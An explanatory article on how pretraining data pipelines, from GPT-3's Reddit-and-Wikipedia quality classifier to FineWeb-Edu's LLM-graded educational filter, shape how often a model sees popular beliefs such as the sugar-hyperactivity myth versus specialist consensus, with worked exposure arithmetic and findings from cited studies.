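# How pretraining data mixtures weigh popular belief against specialist consensus

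## What a pretraining mixture is and how it weighs a claim

A pretraining mixture is the text on which developers first train a large language model, together with each source's share of that text. Web pages make up most of a typical mixture, and reference works, books, scientific papers and computer code supply the rest. The model acquires most of its knowledge at this stage. The mixture largely determines how often the training text contains a popular belief, such as the idea that sugar makes children hyperactive, and how often it contains the conclusions of researchers who have studied the question. Developers set this balance through general decisions about which pages to keep, which duplicates to remove and which sources to repeat, not claim by claim. Post-training, the later stage that turns the model into an assistant, can change its answers, but it starts with a model already influenced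 by the mixture.

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and training adjusts its internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did. Formally, training minimises a loss, the average of −log p, where p is that probability. The loss doesn't measure whether the text is true. Suppose the words "sugar makes children" occur ten times in a corpus, with nothing else to tell the passages apart, and "hyperactive" comes next in nine of them. The model then gets the lowest loss by giving "hyperactive" a probability of 90%, whatever clinical trials found. This is why researchers expect models to reproduce some common human errors, which they call imitative falsehoods.

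Most of the web text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, put it at around 250 billion pages as of November 2023, with three to five billion more arriving each month. Developers turn such an archive into training data in a fairly standard order:

1. They extract the readable text and discard menus and markup.
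2. They filter, starting with crude rules about length, language and repetition. Many then apply a quality classifier, a small model that scores documents so that developers can drop the low scorers.
3. They deduplicate, removing identical or nearly identical documents until one copy, or a few, remain.
4. They weight the sources, and may upweight some of them, usually by repeating their documents.

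Albalak and colleagues caution in their survey that real pipelines skip or reorder steps. They describe selection as assigning each document a whole number: zero if the developers drop it, one if they keep it once, and a larger number if they repeat it.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a pipeline that began with 252.6 billion web documents. Rule-based filters cut these to 38.8 billion, and deduplication reduced them to 9.7 billion, mostly by removing exact copies. A classifier then scored the remaining pages for quality. The team sorted the pages into 24 topics and 20 quality bands, and drew different amounts from each of the 480 resulting buckets. Other developers run their classifiers earlier. The *Ruyi2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pipeline that runs them before deduplication and ends by repeating data to "deliberately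 increase the exposure of verified, high-value data".

A source's reputation is a poor guide to its share of a pretraining mixture. Web pages supplied 76.1% of the tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. A collection of scientific preprints held 21.4 billion tokens and contributed 50.8 billion, so the model was trained on it about 2.4 times over. Wikipedia and its sister project Wikibooks held 3.69 billion tokens and contributed 2.51 billion, about two-thirds of what was available and 0.04% of the mix.

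### Popular and specialist, false and true

A popular belief is a claim that the general public widely holds or repeats, whether true or false. Specialist consensus is what most people with recognised competence in a field accept on a question in that field. The two often coincide. For example, most people and nearly all oncologists think that smoking causes cancer. Where they differ, the specialists are more likely to be right, but they can be wrong, as most geologists were when they rejected continental drift for decades.

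The sugar belief is popular. In *Dispelling the Myth*, Macdonald, Germine and colleagues (2017) surveyed 3,877 American adults with at least some college education about the brain and learning. Among the general public, 59% agreed that children are less attentive after sugary drinks or snacks. Training helps, but 50% of educators and 39% of people who had taken many neuroscience courses still agreed. *The Prevalence of Educational Neuromyths among Hungarian Pre-Service Teachers* (2023) reports that 62.4% of its trainees held the belief.

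The public did better than the neuroscience group on a few statements in the American survey. When asked whether there are periods in childhood after which certain things cannot be learned, 18% of the public gave the answer the researchers counted as wrong, compared with 25% of the neuroscience group. That group had only 234 members, and taking many courses does not make someone a specialist, so the seven-point gap is weak evidence. It is still enough reason not to assume that a popular belief is mistaken.

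The specialist view on sugar also needs careful wording. *The effect of sugar on behavior or cognition in children* (1995), a meta-analysis, pooled 23 studies in which none of the children, parents or research staff knew who had received sugar and who a sweetener. The average effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero for all 14 kinds of outcome. The analysis could not rule out a small effect, or an effect in some subset of children, although a 1994 trial, *Effects of diets high in sucrose or aspartame*, had found no difference on any of 39 measures, even in children described as sugar-sensitive.

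*Nutritional Criminology* (2024) objects that the sugar industry funded some of this research and that artificial sweeteners, the usual comparison, may themselves affect behaviour. *Dietary Carbohydrates and ADHD Symptoms* (Panayotova and Hachmeriyan, 2026) found that 15 of 16 recent studies linked sugary diets with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), its symptoms or related outcomes. But most of the observational studies it reviewed had a moderate to high risk of bias, and children with worse symptoms may simply eat more sugar.

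Specialists can therefore defend only a narrow claim, that in blinded trials eating sugar does not make children measurably more hyperactive. A web page reporting that children with ADHD drink more soda neither asserts nor denies the popular belief, so anyone counting documents has to decide how to classify it.

### An accounting formula for exposure

Exposure is the number of times a model meets a claim in training, after filtering, deduplication and weighting. Since each step either removes documents or repeats them, the total is a sum of products:

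**Exposure to a claim = the sum, over source types, of (documents asserting it) × (share the filter keeps) × (share surviving deduplication) × (times each is shown)**

All four factors refer only to the documents that assert the claim. A filter might keep 10% of forum pages overall but only 2% of those that blame sugar for children's hyperactivity. When developers publish any figures, they almost always give averages rather than figures for a particular claim. The formula shows where a claim can gain or lose weight, but someone still has to measure the values.

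An invented example shows how the steps interact. Suppose a crawl contains 9,000 pages asserting that sugar makes children hyperactive and 1,000 denying it. The filter keeps 20% of the denials but only 5% of the assertions, because many of the assertions are on chatty or badly written pages. Deduplication then removes half of the remaining denials, which are mostly reprints of the same few articles, but only a tenth of the remaining assertions, because parents tend to tell the story in their own words. Finally, the developers upweight a source that contains half of the surviving denials, so the model is trained on those four times each and on everything else once.

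| Stage (all figures invented) | Assertions | Denials | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the crawl | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9 to 1 |
| After the filter | 450 | 200 | 2.25 to 1 |
| After deduplication | 405 | 100 | 4.05 to 1 |
| After upweighting | 405 | 250 | 1.62 to 1 |

The last figure for the denials combines two source types: 50 pages shown four times and 50 shown once.

The filter divided the ratio by four. Deduplication then multiplied it by 1.8, undoing much of the filter's effect, even though its rule had nothing to do with sugar or expertise. Looking only at the filter would suggest that the pipeline strongly favours the specialists, while looking only at deduplication would suggest the opposite. The popular belief is still more common than the specialist view, although the pipeline removed 95.5% of the pages asserting it.

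According to *Olmo 3*, a high number of copies is a weak sign that a document is good, and aggressive deduplication removes that signal. The team accepted the loss because it planned to reintroduce repetition afterwards for pages its classifier scored highly. Duplicate counts in finished corpora also need careful interpretation, because some of the duplicates are deliberate. In *What's in My Big Data?*, Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) built tools for searching and counting in ten large corpora. They found that duplicates made up about half of the documents in one corpus, RedPajama, and more than 60% in another, The Pile, and they attributed the figure for The Pile to oversampling.

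### Mentions, exposures and beliefs

The formula counts documents that assert a claim, but a page may mention a claim to refute it. An article headed "Does sugar make children hyperactive?" that refutes the idea uses most of the same words as one that asserts it, so a keyword search will wrongly count it as support.

Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) faced a simpler version of this problem in *NanoKnow*, which traces quiz answers to the training data of nanochat, a family of small open models. For 73.9% of the questions in one set, a retrieved document contained the text of the right answer, but a language model that read the surrounding passages confirmed that they answered the question in only 66.2% of cases. One rejected passage, about Icelandic musicians, matched a question about a Justin Bieber song because it contained the name Rihanna. Telling a rebuttal from an endorsement is harder, since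 both are on topic.

Even a correct label might not determine how a document affects the model. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on invented documents that presented a false claim as fact. In one variant, they put a notice at the top of each document saying that it was synthetic and meant to instil a falsehood. The notices weakened the model's acceptance of absurd claims, such as gravity following an inverse cube law, but had little or no effect on more plausible falsehoods, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane. The experiment did not test pretraining, and each document still argued for the claim below the notice, whereas a proper debunking argues against it. The result gives reason to doubt that a disclaimer cancels the effect of training on a document, but it does not show how well rebuttals work.

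A model may also fail to reproduce an answer that appears in its training data. Gu and colleagues found that the larger nanochat models were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answer appeared in 51 or more documents as on those whose answer appeared in one to five. Yet the 1.9-billion-parameter model (parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model) gave the exact answer to only about a fifth of the questions answered in its training data. On questions for which the search found no supporting document, its accuracy was 0.8%.

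Those questions also had one agreed answer each. In the sugar example, both sides end up with well over 51 showings, and we cannot predict from frequency results which side a model would repeat. Finding out how models settle contradictions takes separate experiments. *Humans are more gullible than LLMs in believing common psychological myths* (2025) starts from the same observation, that training data probably includes both text promoting popular myths and text refuting them. A model may well learn both, and repeat the myth when continuing a parenting forum thread but the refutation when continuing a journal abstract.

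### What a data ablation can detect

Researchers measure a source's effect on a model with a data ablation, in which they train otherwise identical models on data that differ in one respect and compare the results. *SmolLM2* (2025) compared English web datasets by training a model on 350 billion tokens from each, with the same model configuration and training settings. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) trained 1,050 models, one for each combination of 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three random seeds. One of the recipes is an existing corpus with Reddit removed. Reddit is a plausible stand-in for popular talk, so comparing models trained with and without it seems close to the ideal experiment for measuring the influence of popular belief.

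Average benchmark scores are a poor way to detect whether a model favors popular belief or specialist consensus. Magnusson and colleagues judged their models by average accuracy on ten multiple-choice benchmarks covering subjects such as school science and common sense, where most questions have settled answers. If one question in a thousand concerned sugar and hyperactivity, a model that changed its answer would move the score by only a tenth of a percentage point. Changing the random seed alone produced a standard deviation of up to two percentage points for some recipes on most of the tests.

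The choice of tests also biases the results. The *Olmo 3* team picked benchmarks to favour science, medical and laboratory knowledge, mathematics and code. It also dropped some noisy benchmarks, particularly sets of yes-or-no questions, because models kept switching between the more common answer and the less common one. A disputed claim would most naturally appear as a yes-or-no question. The ranking of corpora also depends on the skill being tested. *Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) compared small models and found that the corpus that was better for judging whether sentences are acceptable was worse for tracking changes in a described situation.

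An ablation that tested the question directly could still answer it. The *DataDecide* models are public, so a researcher could present the sugar claim, in many wordings, to the versions trained with and without Reddit. Ablations are practical because these models are small, but they may be too small to retain enough facts to favor either the popular belief or the specialist consensus. The largest has about a billion parameters, and the 561-million-parameter nanochat models that Gu and colleagues tested gave exact answers to fewer than 1% of questions whose answers were in their training data.

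## GPT-3's filter: Reddit votes, Wikipedia and books as the standard of quality

In 2020, OpenAI built an early and much-copied quality filter for its language model GPT-3. OpenAI's researchers trained a classifier to find web pages that resembled Wikipedia articles, books and pages that Reddit users had voted for. They did not define quality in writing or check whether pages were accurate, so the filter could favor specialist consensus only indirectly, through whatever the examples had in common.

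### Three votes on Reddit

The Reddit examples came from WebText, the dataset OpenAI had built for its earlier model, GPT-2. Radford, Wu and colleagues explain in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that much of Common Crawl was unintelligible and that paying people to sort it by hand would have cost too much, so they used judgements that Reddit users had already made for free. Reddit users post links and vote on one another's posts, which gives each post a score called karma. The team collected every outside page linked in a post with at least three karma, a sign that others had found the link "interesting, educational, or just funny". This gave 45 million links and, after deduplication and cleaning, just over 8 million documents. The team removed Wikipedia pages because other datasets already used them and the overlap could have confused its tests.

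OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the documentation of an open version of the dataset, calls Reddit "decentralized curation". The curation was undemanding, since a parent's funny account of a birthday party and a careful article on the sugar trials could both get the three votes required. A page with 30,000 votes counted no more than a page with three.

In practice, Reddit votes selected a lot of journalism. OpenAI did not release WebText, so *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2022) examined an open replica. In the replica, 1% of the 311,000 web domains supplied 75% of the documents. The BBC and the *Guardian* supplied the most, with 1.5% each, and the *Daily Mail* was ninth with 0.77%. On a subject like sugar and behaviour, such a corpus probably contains mostly reporters' accounts of what researchers or parents think.

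### How the classifier scored and sampled pages

Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, used logistic regression, one of the simplest kinds of classifier. A program splits a page into words and counts them, with a hash function assigning each word to one of a fixed number of slots. Every slot has a weight, and the page's score is

**score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))**

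where x₁, x₂ and so on are the counts, w₁, w₂ and so on the weights, and b a constant. The result always lies between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the weights so that the reference set scores close to 1 and the contrasting examples close to 0.

The reference set was WebText, Wikipedia and a collection of books from the web. The contrasting examples were unfiltered Common Crawl pages, which nobody had judged to be bad. The score therefore measures how much closer a page's vocabulary is to the reference set's than to the general web's. It carries almost no information about what the page asserts, because a rebuttal of the sugar belief uses most of the same words as an endorsement.

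OpenAI did not apply a fixed cut-off. For each page, a program drew a random number from a Pareto distribution, which yields mostly small numbers and occasionally a large one, and kept the page if the number exceeded 1 − score. With the setting Brown and colleagues chose (α = 9), the chance of keeping a page works out as

**P(keep) = (2 − score)^−9**

A page with a score of 0 had a 0.2% chance of being kept, a page with 0.5 had 2.6%, and a page with 0.9 had 42%. Brown and colleagues wanted to keep mostly high-scoring pages while admitting some unlike the reference set. They set the filter's parameter to 9 to match the scores that WebText received, so Reddit's voters influenced how strict the filter was as well as which pages it favored.

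Filtering reduced 45 terabytes of compressed text to 570 gigabytes. The team reports that the reweighting improved quality, measured as lower loss on several samples of text unlike the training data. This measure does not assess factual accuracy.

### The source weights

The filtered crawl was one of five sources. OpenAI sampled more often from the sources it considered better, accepting a little overfitting (learning particular documents too closely) in exchange.

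| Source | Tokens available | Share of available text | Share of training mix | Times shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl, filtered | 410 billion | 82% | 60% | 0.44 |
| WebText2 | 19 billion | 4% | 22% | 2.9 |
| Books1 | 12 billion | 2% | 8% | 1.9 |
| Books2 | 55 billion | 11% | 8% | 0.43 |
| Wikipedia | 3 billion | 0.6% | 3% | 3.4 |

The third column is calculated from the second. The other figures are OpenAI's, and its shares of the mix add up to 101% because they are rounded. WebText2 is a larger version of WebText. None of the five sources is a collection of journal articles.

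Wikipedia was repeated most often in training, but pages linked from Reddit gained far more share, rising from 4% of the available text to 22% of the mix. Reddit's votes influenced the mix twice, by helping to select the filter's reference set and by selecting pages that were included directly.

The sampling rule and the weights together give a rough estimate of how often a single document appeared in training, leaving deduplication aside. A Wikipedia article appeared 3.4 times on average. A crawl page with a score of 0.9 appeared about 0.19 times (0.42 × 0.44), and a page with a score of 0 appeared fewer than 0.001 times. So about 18 web pages scoring 0.9 that repeat the sugar belief would get as much exposure as one Wikipedia article rejecting it. But Wikipedia has only a handful of articles on any such question, while the web may have thousands of pages.

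### Which schools' newspapers scored higher

Gururangan and colleagues studied whose writing such a filter lets through. Web pages rarely include information about their authors, so the researchers used American high school newspapers, which are the same kind of publication but come from very different places. They collected articles published between 2010 and 2019 from schools that used one website template. After cleaning, they matched the remaining 910,000 articles from 1,410 schools to census figures and school statistics.

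Researchers rebuilt GPT-3's filter from OpenAI's description. As reference text, they used 80 million words each from a replica of WebText, Wikipedia and a corpus called Books3. They compared this with 240 million words from a September 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. The rebuilt classifier distinguished the two groups with 91.7% accuracy. It is only a close copy because OpenAI had not disclosed its book collection or exact settings.

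Subject and style strongly affected an article's score. Among 10,000 opinion pieces, an article entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than one about food, and one about sport scored 25 points higher than one about food. Doubling the length added nine points, while using "I", "we" or "you" lowered the score by five. A student's first-hand account of a school meal would therefore score badly, regardless of its claims about nutrition.

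The researchers then averaged the scores for each of 968 schools and compared them with local conditions. Larger schools scored higher, as did schools in richer, more urban and better-educated areas. Each effect was small when they held the others constant:

- 17 percentage points more adults with a degree went with one extra point of average score.
- 14 percentage points more urban residents also went with one point.
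- So did a doubling of house prices or a quadrupling of the school's size.
- Public schools scored 1.5 points higher than comparable private ones.

These factors explained only 14% of the variation between schools, but OpenAI's sampling rule magnifies small differences. The gap between an entirely rural and an entirely urban county was about seven points, and raising a page's score from 0.50 to 0.57 increases its chance of being kept by about half, from 2.6% to 4.0%.

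Gururangan and colleagues describe the result as a language ideology. Sociolinguists use the term for shared, mostly unspoken assumptions about proper speech and writing that end up justifying who is listened to. Someone who takes a newspaper's prose as the model of good English will judge a rural teenager's prose to be worse, and may never notice having chosen a standard. The researchers argue that nobody can build a corpus without such assumptions, and they ask developers to state and defend theirs.

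The argument is about whose language a model learns from, not which claims it learns. A well-funded suburban newspaper can repeat the sugar myth in excellent prose. If prosperous and educated writers hold a misconception as often as everyone else, a filter that favours them doesn't change the balance of claims in the training data.

### Scores against accuracy, exam marks and prizes

The same researchers also tested accuracy more directly. They took a published list of news outlets that a media-rating website had graded for factual reliability, and scored 9,900 articles from reliable outlets and 7,700 from unreliable ones. The two sets of scores did not differ statistically significantly (p = 0.085), and many articles from unreliable outlets scored high. A sample this large should have revealed even a modest difference, so any real difference is probably small.

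The ratings applied to whole outlets, and unreliable outlets also publish accurate stories, which could obscure any real difference. News is also a hard case for the filter because disreputable sites have good reason to imitate the style of reputable ones. The result might be different for health pages, since people selling miracle cures don't usually write like an encyclopaedia. Still, this comparison comes closest to measuring whether the filter selected for truth, and it found no evidence that it did.

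Two further comparisons suggest that the filter selected for subject and genre, and barely separated good work from bad within a genre. The researchers used it to score 12,100 essays from TOEFL, an English exam for non-native speakers. The scores correlated only weakly with the examiners' marks (r = 0.12) but depended heavily on the essay question. Essays on whether advertisements make products seem better than they are scored far above essays on whether it is best to travel in a group, a question that tends to bring out personal stories. Among Pulitzer Prize-winning books, non-fiction and novels scored well, but poetry and plays scored below amateur fan fiction.

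Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for general readers, conclude from these findings that deciding what counts as better training data is "a subjective question of values and norms". (Smith also co-authored the school newspaper study.) That seems right for choosing between poetry and fan fiction, or between dialects, but less convincing for factual reliability. How much correctness should count in a training mixture depends on values, but whether a page reports the blinded sugar trials correctly does not.

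### Whose websites the filters drop

School newspapers are a narrow sample written by non-specialists. Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) included working adults in *AboutMe*. They found 10.3 million websites in Common Crawl with an "about" page, where the owners describe themselves, and automatically extracted their topics, occupations and locations. They then ran ten filters on another page chosen at random from each site. Four were classifiers that used the rebuilt GPT-3 design with different reference sets. One measured how predictable a page was to a simple language model trained on Wikipedia, one applied fixed rules about length and repetition, and four tried to detect whether a page was in English.

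For each classifier, the researchers identified which sites scored in the bottom tenth and which scored in the top tenth. If a filter treated all groups alike, every group would have 10% of its pages in the bottom tenth and 10% in the top tenth.

| Reference set | Most often in the bottom tenth | Most often in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit links, Wikipedia and books (GPT-3's) | Home inspectors 33%, realtors 24%, real estate agents 23% | Correspondents 38%, game developers 37%, game designers 36% |
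| Reddit links only | Home inspectors 31%, residential specialists 27%, realtors 26% | Game developers 43%, game designers 39%, data scientists 35% |
| Wikipedia only | Wedding planners 21%, home inspectors 20%, dental assistants 20% | Laureates 35%, sopranos 33%, conductors 32% |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | Quilters 25%, home inspectors 24%, crafters 24% | Correspondents 32%, mayors 30%, co-writers 30% |

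Each classifier gave higher scores to the occupations that were common in its examples. Reddit's users link to pages about games and software, and Wikipedia has many articles on musicians. Scores by topic followed the same pattern. With GPT-3's reference set, 21% of sites about homes scored in the bottom tenth, the highest share of any topic, followed by real estate and by cleaning and repairs (18% each). News sites had the highest share in the top tenth, at 27%.

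Region mattered mainly for the English detectors. One of them, CLD2, removed pages from Eastern Asia 2.4 times as often as pages from Northern Europe. Some of the lost pages mixed English with Chinese or another language, and others were in English but full of names that the software misclassified as foreign text. The rule-based filter showed a smaller gap, removing 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 26% from Northern Europe.

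The researchers had expected organisations, with their professional editors, to score higher than individuals. With GPT-3's reference set, 15% of individuals' pages reached the top tenth, compared with 8% of organisations' pages. Shops and service companies explain part of this gap, but individuals scored significantly higher within 92% of the topics. This could matter for specialist consensus because medical societies and public health agencies publish as organisations, though the study did not examine them separately.

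### Specialists on both sides of the cut

Some of these results favour specialists. With GPT-3's reference set, sites about research and universities ranked in the top tenth 22% of the time, more than twice the average, and historians' sites did so 34% of the time. Personal blogs ranked in the bottom tenth 16% of the time. The filter was more likely to remove a parent's post about a sugar-fuelled party than a university's page about the trials. But news sites gained more than universities did, and a newspaper may repeat the belief or correct it.

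The filter scored other specialists poorly. Home inspectors know more about damp and faulty wiring than most correspondents do, yet a third of their pages were in the bottom tenth, as were 16% of pages from the group of sites about insurance and dental care. Lucy and colleagues also compared all of an occupation's pages with those that used more of its technical vocabulary than average. The more technical pages scored higher in occupations that already did well, but the same or lower in occupations at the bottom.

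Academics' pages could instead be removed by the language filter. That filter, CLD2, removed 5% of pages overall, but 8% of pages from research and university sites and 13% of pages whose owners called themselves laureates. A likely reason is that academic pages often contain names and passages in other languages. A pipeline that used Wikipedia as its standard of quality could therefore still lose the pages of some scholars who have Wikipedia articles.

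Across several hundred occupations, the scores from GPT-3's reference set correlated with social prestige at r = 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the variation. The correlation with salary was weaker and not statistically significant. Prestige is an imperfect proxy for expertise, but the result is consistent with the other evidence. The filter measured resemblance to journalism, encyclopaedia articles and books, so it favoured experts and non-experts who write in those forms over experts whose knowledge appears on a price list or a service page.

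Neither study shows how much of this reached the model. Lucy and colleagues ran each filter separately, whereas real pipelines combine them, and they did not check the accuracy of the pages the filters removed. They also reused the filter that Gururangan and colleagues had rebuilt, so the two studies would share any mistake in it. Neither team trained a language model on the filtered text. The evidence therefore covers only the filter's part in the exposure formula, and it is about types of writer rather than claims.

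### What later developers kept

Google's researchers reused nearly all of GPT-3's filter design for their GLaM model. *GLaM* (2021) describes a linear classifier trained on Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites, with a Pareto rule that let in some low-scoring pages to limit the classifier's biases. The team set the mixture weights differently, based on how well each source performed in a smaller model, and limited the weights of small sources such as Wikipedia to avoid repeating them too often. Wikipedia still made up 6% of the mix, twice its share in GPT-3.

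Other developers kept the classifier but changed its examples of good text. According to Lucy and colleagues, the developers of The Pile used only Reddit links. Meta's LLaMA and the open dataset RedPajama used pages that Wikipedia cites as references, so their filters indirectly adopted the rules Wikipedia's editors follow when choosing sources. In 2024 the DataComp-LM project compared GPT-3's reference set with alternatives that included explanations written for laypeople.

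Gopher, Chinchilla and RefinedWeb used fixed rules instead of a reference set. Gopher's rules, for example, required a page to have between 50 and 100,000 words and at least two of eight common English words such as "the" and "with". Rules like these don't depend on Wikipedia or Reddit, but they still affect some subjects more than others. In the AboutMe data, they removed 47% of pages from fashion sites and 19% from law firms' sites, mostly because the fashion pages had too little text.

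More recent experiments cast doubt on whether developers need to filter for quality at all. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026) compared models trained on unfiltered Common Crawl with models trained on five filtered versions. Models with at least 330 million parameters did better on the unfiltered text after enough training. In that comparison the pool held only 670 million tokens, which the models read many times over, so discarding any of it was a disadvantage. GPT-3's developers, by contrast, had so much text that the model saw less than half of even the filtered crawl. The 2026 experiments again mainly measured the loss, so they don't show whether the models trained on unfiltered text also picked up more popular misconceptions.

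## FineWeb-Edu: a language model grades what is educational

GPT-3's developers defined quality by example, but in 2024 Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, wrote a definition in words and had a language model apply it to find web pages that would be useful in schools. *The FineWeb Datasets* (Penedo, Kydlíček et al., 2024) describes the result, FineWeb-Edu. The team started from FineWeb, its cleaned and deduplicated collection of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, and kept 1.3 trillion, about 9%. Meta and Microsoft had already used similar filters for Llama 3 and Phi-3 but had not released the data.

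### How the grading worked

Llama-3-70B-Instruct, an assistant model from Meta, graded 460,000 randomly chosen FineWeb pages from 0 to 5. Running a model that large over the whole of FineWeb would have cost too much, so the team trained a small classifier to imitate its grades. The classifier uses an existing model that converts a text into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for similar texts. The team left that model unchanged and fitted a linear formula on top of it:

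**score = b + w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + …**

Here e₁, e₂ and so on are the numbers in the page's embedding. Training on 410,000 of Llama's grades set the constant b and the weights w₁, w₂ and so on. The team rounded each score to a whole number and kept pages with 3 or more, so a raw score of about 2.5 was enough. The embedding model takes at most 512 tokens at a time, so the classifier probably scores a long article on its first few hundred words. If an article opens with a popular belief and refutes it later, its score would then depend mostly on the opening.

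The team tested the classifier on the remaining 50,000 graded pages, treating Llama's grades as correct, and reported an F1 score of 82%. F1 combines the share of kept pages that deserved keeping with the share of deserving pages that were kept. More detailed counts in *Text Classification*, the classifier's documentation, show a weaker result. Llama gave 4,339 of the test pages a 3 or more, and the classifier kept only 2,679 of them, or 62%. It also kept 834 pages that Llama had given a 1 or 2. These counts give an F1 of about 68% for the kept pages. The published 82% is probably an average of that figure and the much higher F1 for dropped pages, most of which were easy to reject.

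So a page is kept only if Llama rated similar text as educational and the classifier detects the similarity.

### What earns a point

Hugging Face's prompt told Llama to judge whether a page would be useful for teaching "from primary school to grade school levels", and to add a point for each criterion the page met. In paraphrase, the five points are for:

1. some basic information on an educational topic, even among advertisements;
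2. material that has to do with education, though it may be superficial, disorganised or a poor match for educational standards;
3. a coherent page that introduces key concepts from school curricula, like the opening of a textbook chapter;
4. a clearly and consistently written page that is highly useful at grade-school level or below, perhaps with exercises and solutions;
5. an outstanding page, easy to follow and thoroughly reasoned, without "any non-educational or complex content".

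None of the criteria mentions accuracy, evidence, sources or what specialists think. A page could meet all five while teaching something false.

Llama's grades may have reflected factual accuracy anyway. It had to justify each grade briefly, and a model that can identify a page as nonsense will probably not rate it as outstanding teaching material. This might work for claims that the Earth is flat, but it is less likely to work for the claim that sugar causes hyperactivity, which half of the educators in Macdonald and colleagues' survey believed. Any such check would also depend on what Llama learned from its own pretraining mixture, so a misconception common in that mixture could pass into the next one.

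The prompt also penalises difficulty. Penedo and colleagues aimed it at school level to stop Llama from favouring highly technical pages, such as the abstracts of scientific preprints. An abstract of the 1995 meta-analysis on sugar would lose points for complexity, while a plain summary of the same findings could score well. According to the classifier's documentation, it may therefore perform worse on text for higher education or specialised fields.

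### What the test gains measure

To compare datasets, Penedo and colleagues trained models of 1.71 billion parameters on 350 billion tokens each. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised accuracy from 33% to 37% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and from 46% to 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions. Guessing gets about 25% on MMLU, so the gain there was from about 8 points above chance to about 12. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU after 38 billion tokens, while a model trained on Matrix, the next-best open dataset on that test, needed about 300 billion.

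These improvements are real, but Hugging Face selected pages that teach the school curriculum and then tested the models on it. The team also chose the cut-off of 3 by comparing benchmark results, where stricter filtering improved scores on knowledge and reasoning but lowered them on some other tests. *FineWeb*, the project's online report, describes a looser version of the dataset with 5.4 trillion tokens.

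School exams reward knowing the right response to questions with accepted answers. They may also partly test whether a model rejects popular misconceptions, because examiners often use these as wrong options. For example, a pupil or a model would lose a mark for answering that summer comes when the Earth is nearest the sun. But the published scores don't separate such questions from the rest, and they don't cover beliefs outside the syllabus, such as those behind most parental advice about sugar.

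Fan, Paparas and colleagues (2026), in *The Magic Correlations*, found that the science gain held up in other mixtures, but a gain outside science did not. They trained models with 240 million and 1 billion parameters on nine mixtures. Each mixture took 25%, 45% or 65% of its text from one of three web datasets and the rest from code and reference sources. They compared FineWeb-Edu with RefinedWeb, a web dataset without an educational filter.

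| Change in accuracy with FineWeb-Edu | 240 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions | +2.1 points | +2.5 points |
| Inference between sentences | +5.0 points | −4.4 points |

The inference tests require a model to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The reversal on these tests became smaller after later training on instructions but did not disappear. Fan and colleagues conclude that developers should not choose data for a large model based only on experiments with a small one. This also applies to FineWeb-Edu's ablation, which used a model with 1.71 billion parameters, small by current standards.

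RefinedWeb and FineWeb-Edu come from different pipelines, so something other than the educational grades could have caused part of the difference between them. The inference category also contains only four tests. The science result is more reliable because it is in the same direction at both sizes and agrees with Hugging Face's result.

### Better scores without a better idea of quality

The models' better exam results do not prove that the filter found better text in the sense its designers intended. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested that inference on filters of GPT-3's type in *The Data-Quality Illusion*. They trained models with 350 million parameters on the pages that such filters scored highest. They repeated this with several reference sets, including scientific blogs and papers, answers written by OpenAI's models, and ARC's easier questions.

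Stricter filtering generally raised accuracy on ARC. If the filter worked by finding pages like the reference set, stricter filtering should also have made the models better at predicting that set. This happened when ARC was the reference set. With the other reference sets, the models' loss on the set fell at first and then rose as the filter became stricter. For two of them, the strictest filters produced models that predicted the reference set worse than a model trained on unfiltered web text did.

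The explanation lies in what the classifier calculates. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a page the score

**score = p(reference) / (p(reference) + p(web))**

where the two terms are how probable such a page is in the reference set and on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the reference set and 1% of the web, and another kind makes up 10% of both. The first scores 0.67 and the second 0.50, although the second is five times as common in the reference set. The filter therefore rewards pages for being unlike the general web, as well as for being like the examples. Nait Saada and colleagues sum this up as removing bad text rather than imitating good text, and they called the paper's 2026 version *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*.

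They also proposed a test of whether a ranking tracks quality. If one text is cleaner than another, they argue, a model trained on the clean text should beat a model trained on the dirty text even at predicting dirty text, because clean text is easier to learn from. This mostly held when they made text dirty by shuffling the tokens in some documents. It failed for the classifier's rankings, which they think are closer to a measure of style and subject. The test is demanding, and a filter could fail it and still be useful.

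FineWeb-Edu has no reference set, so the formula doesn't apply to it directly, but the warning about reasoning backwards does. A higher MMLU score is good evidence that a filter helps with MMLU, but much weaker evidence that it identifies text a teacher, let alone a specialist, would call good.

### Which kinds of text gain

Penedo and colleagues compared the subjects of 50,000 pages sampled from FineWeb with those of 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu. The filter greatly increased the share of pages about education and teaching, and about history, culture and politics. It reduced the share about business, finance and law, about entertainment, and about travel and property.

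They also measured how well models trained on each dataset predicted other kinds of writing, using perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens, so lower is better.

| Text to predict | Perplexity after FineWeb | Perplexity after FineWeb-Edu |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific preprints from arXiv | 32.3 | 23.4 |
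| Academic papers | 12.2 | 10.2 |
| Wikipedia on nutrition | 10.1 | 8.5 |
| Wikipedia on exercise | 11.9 | 14.0 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 |
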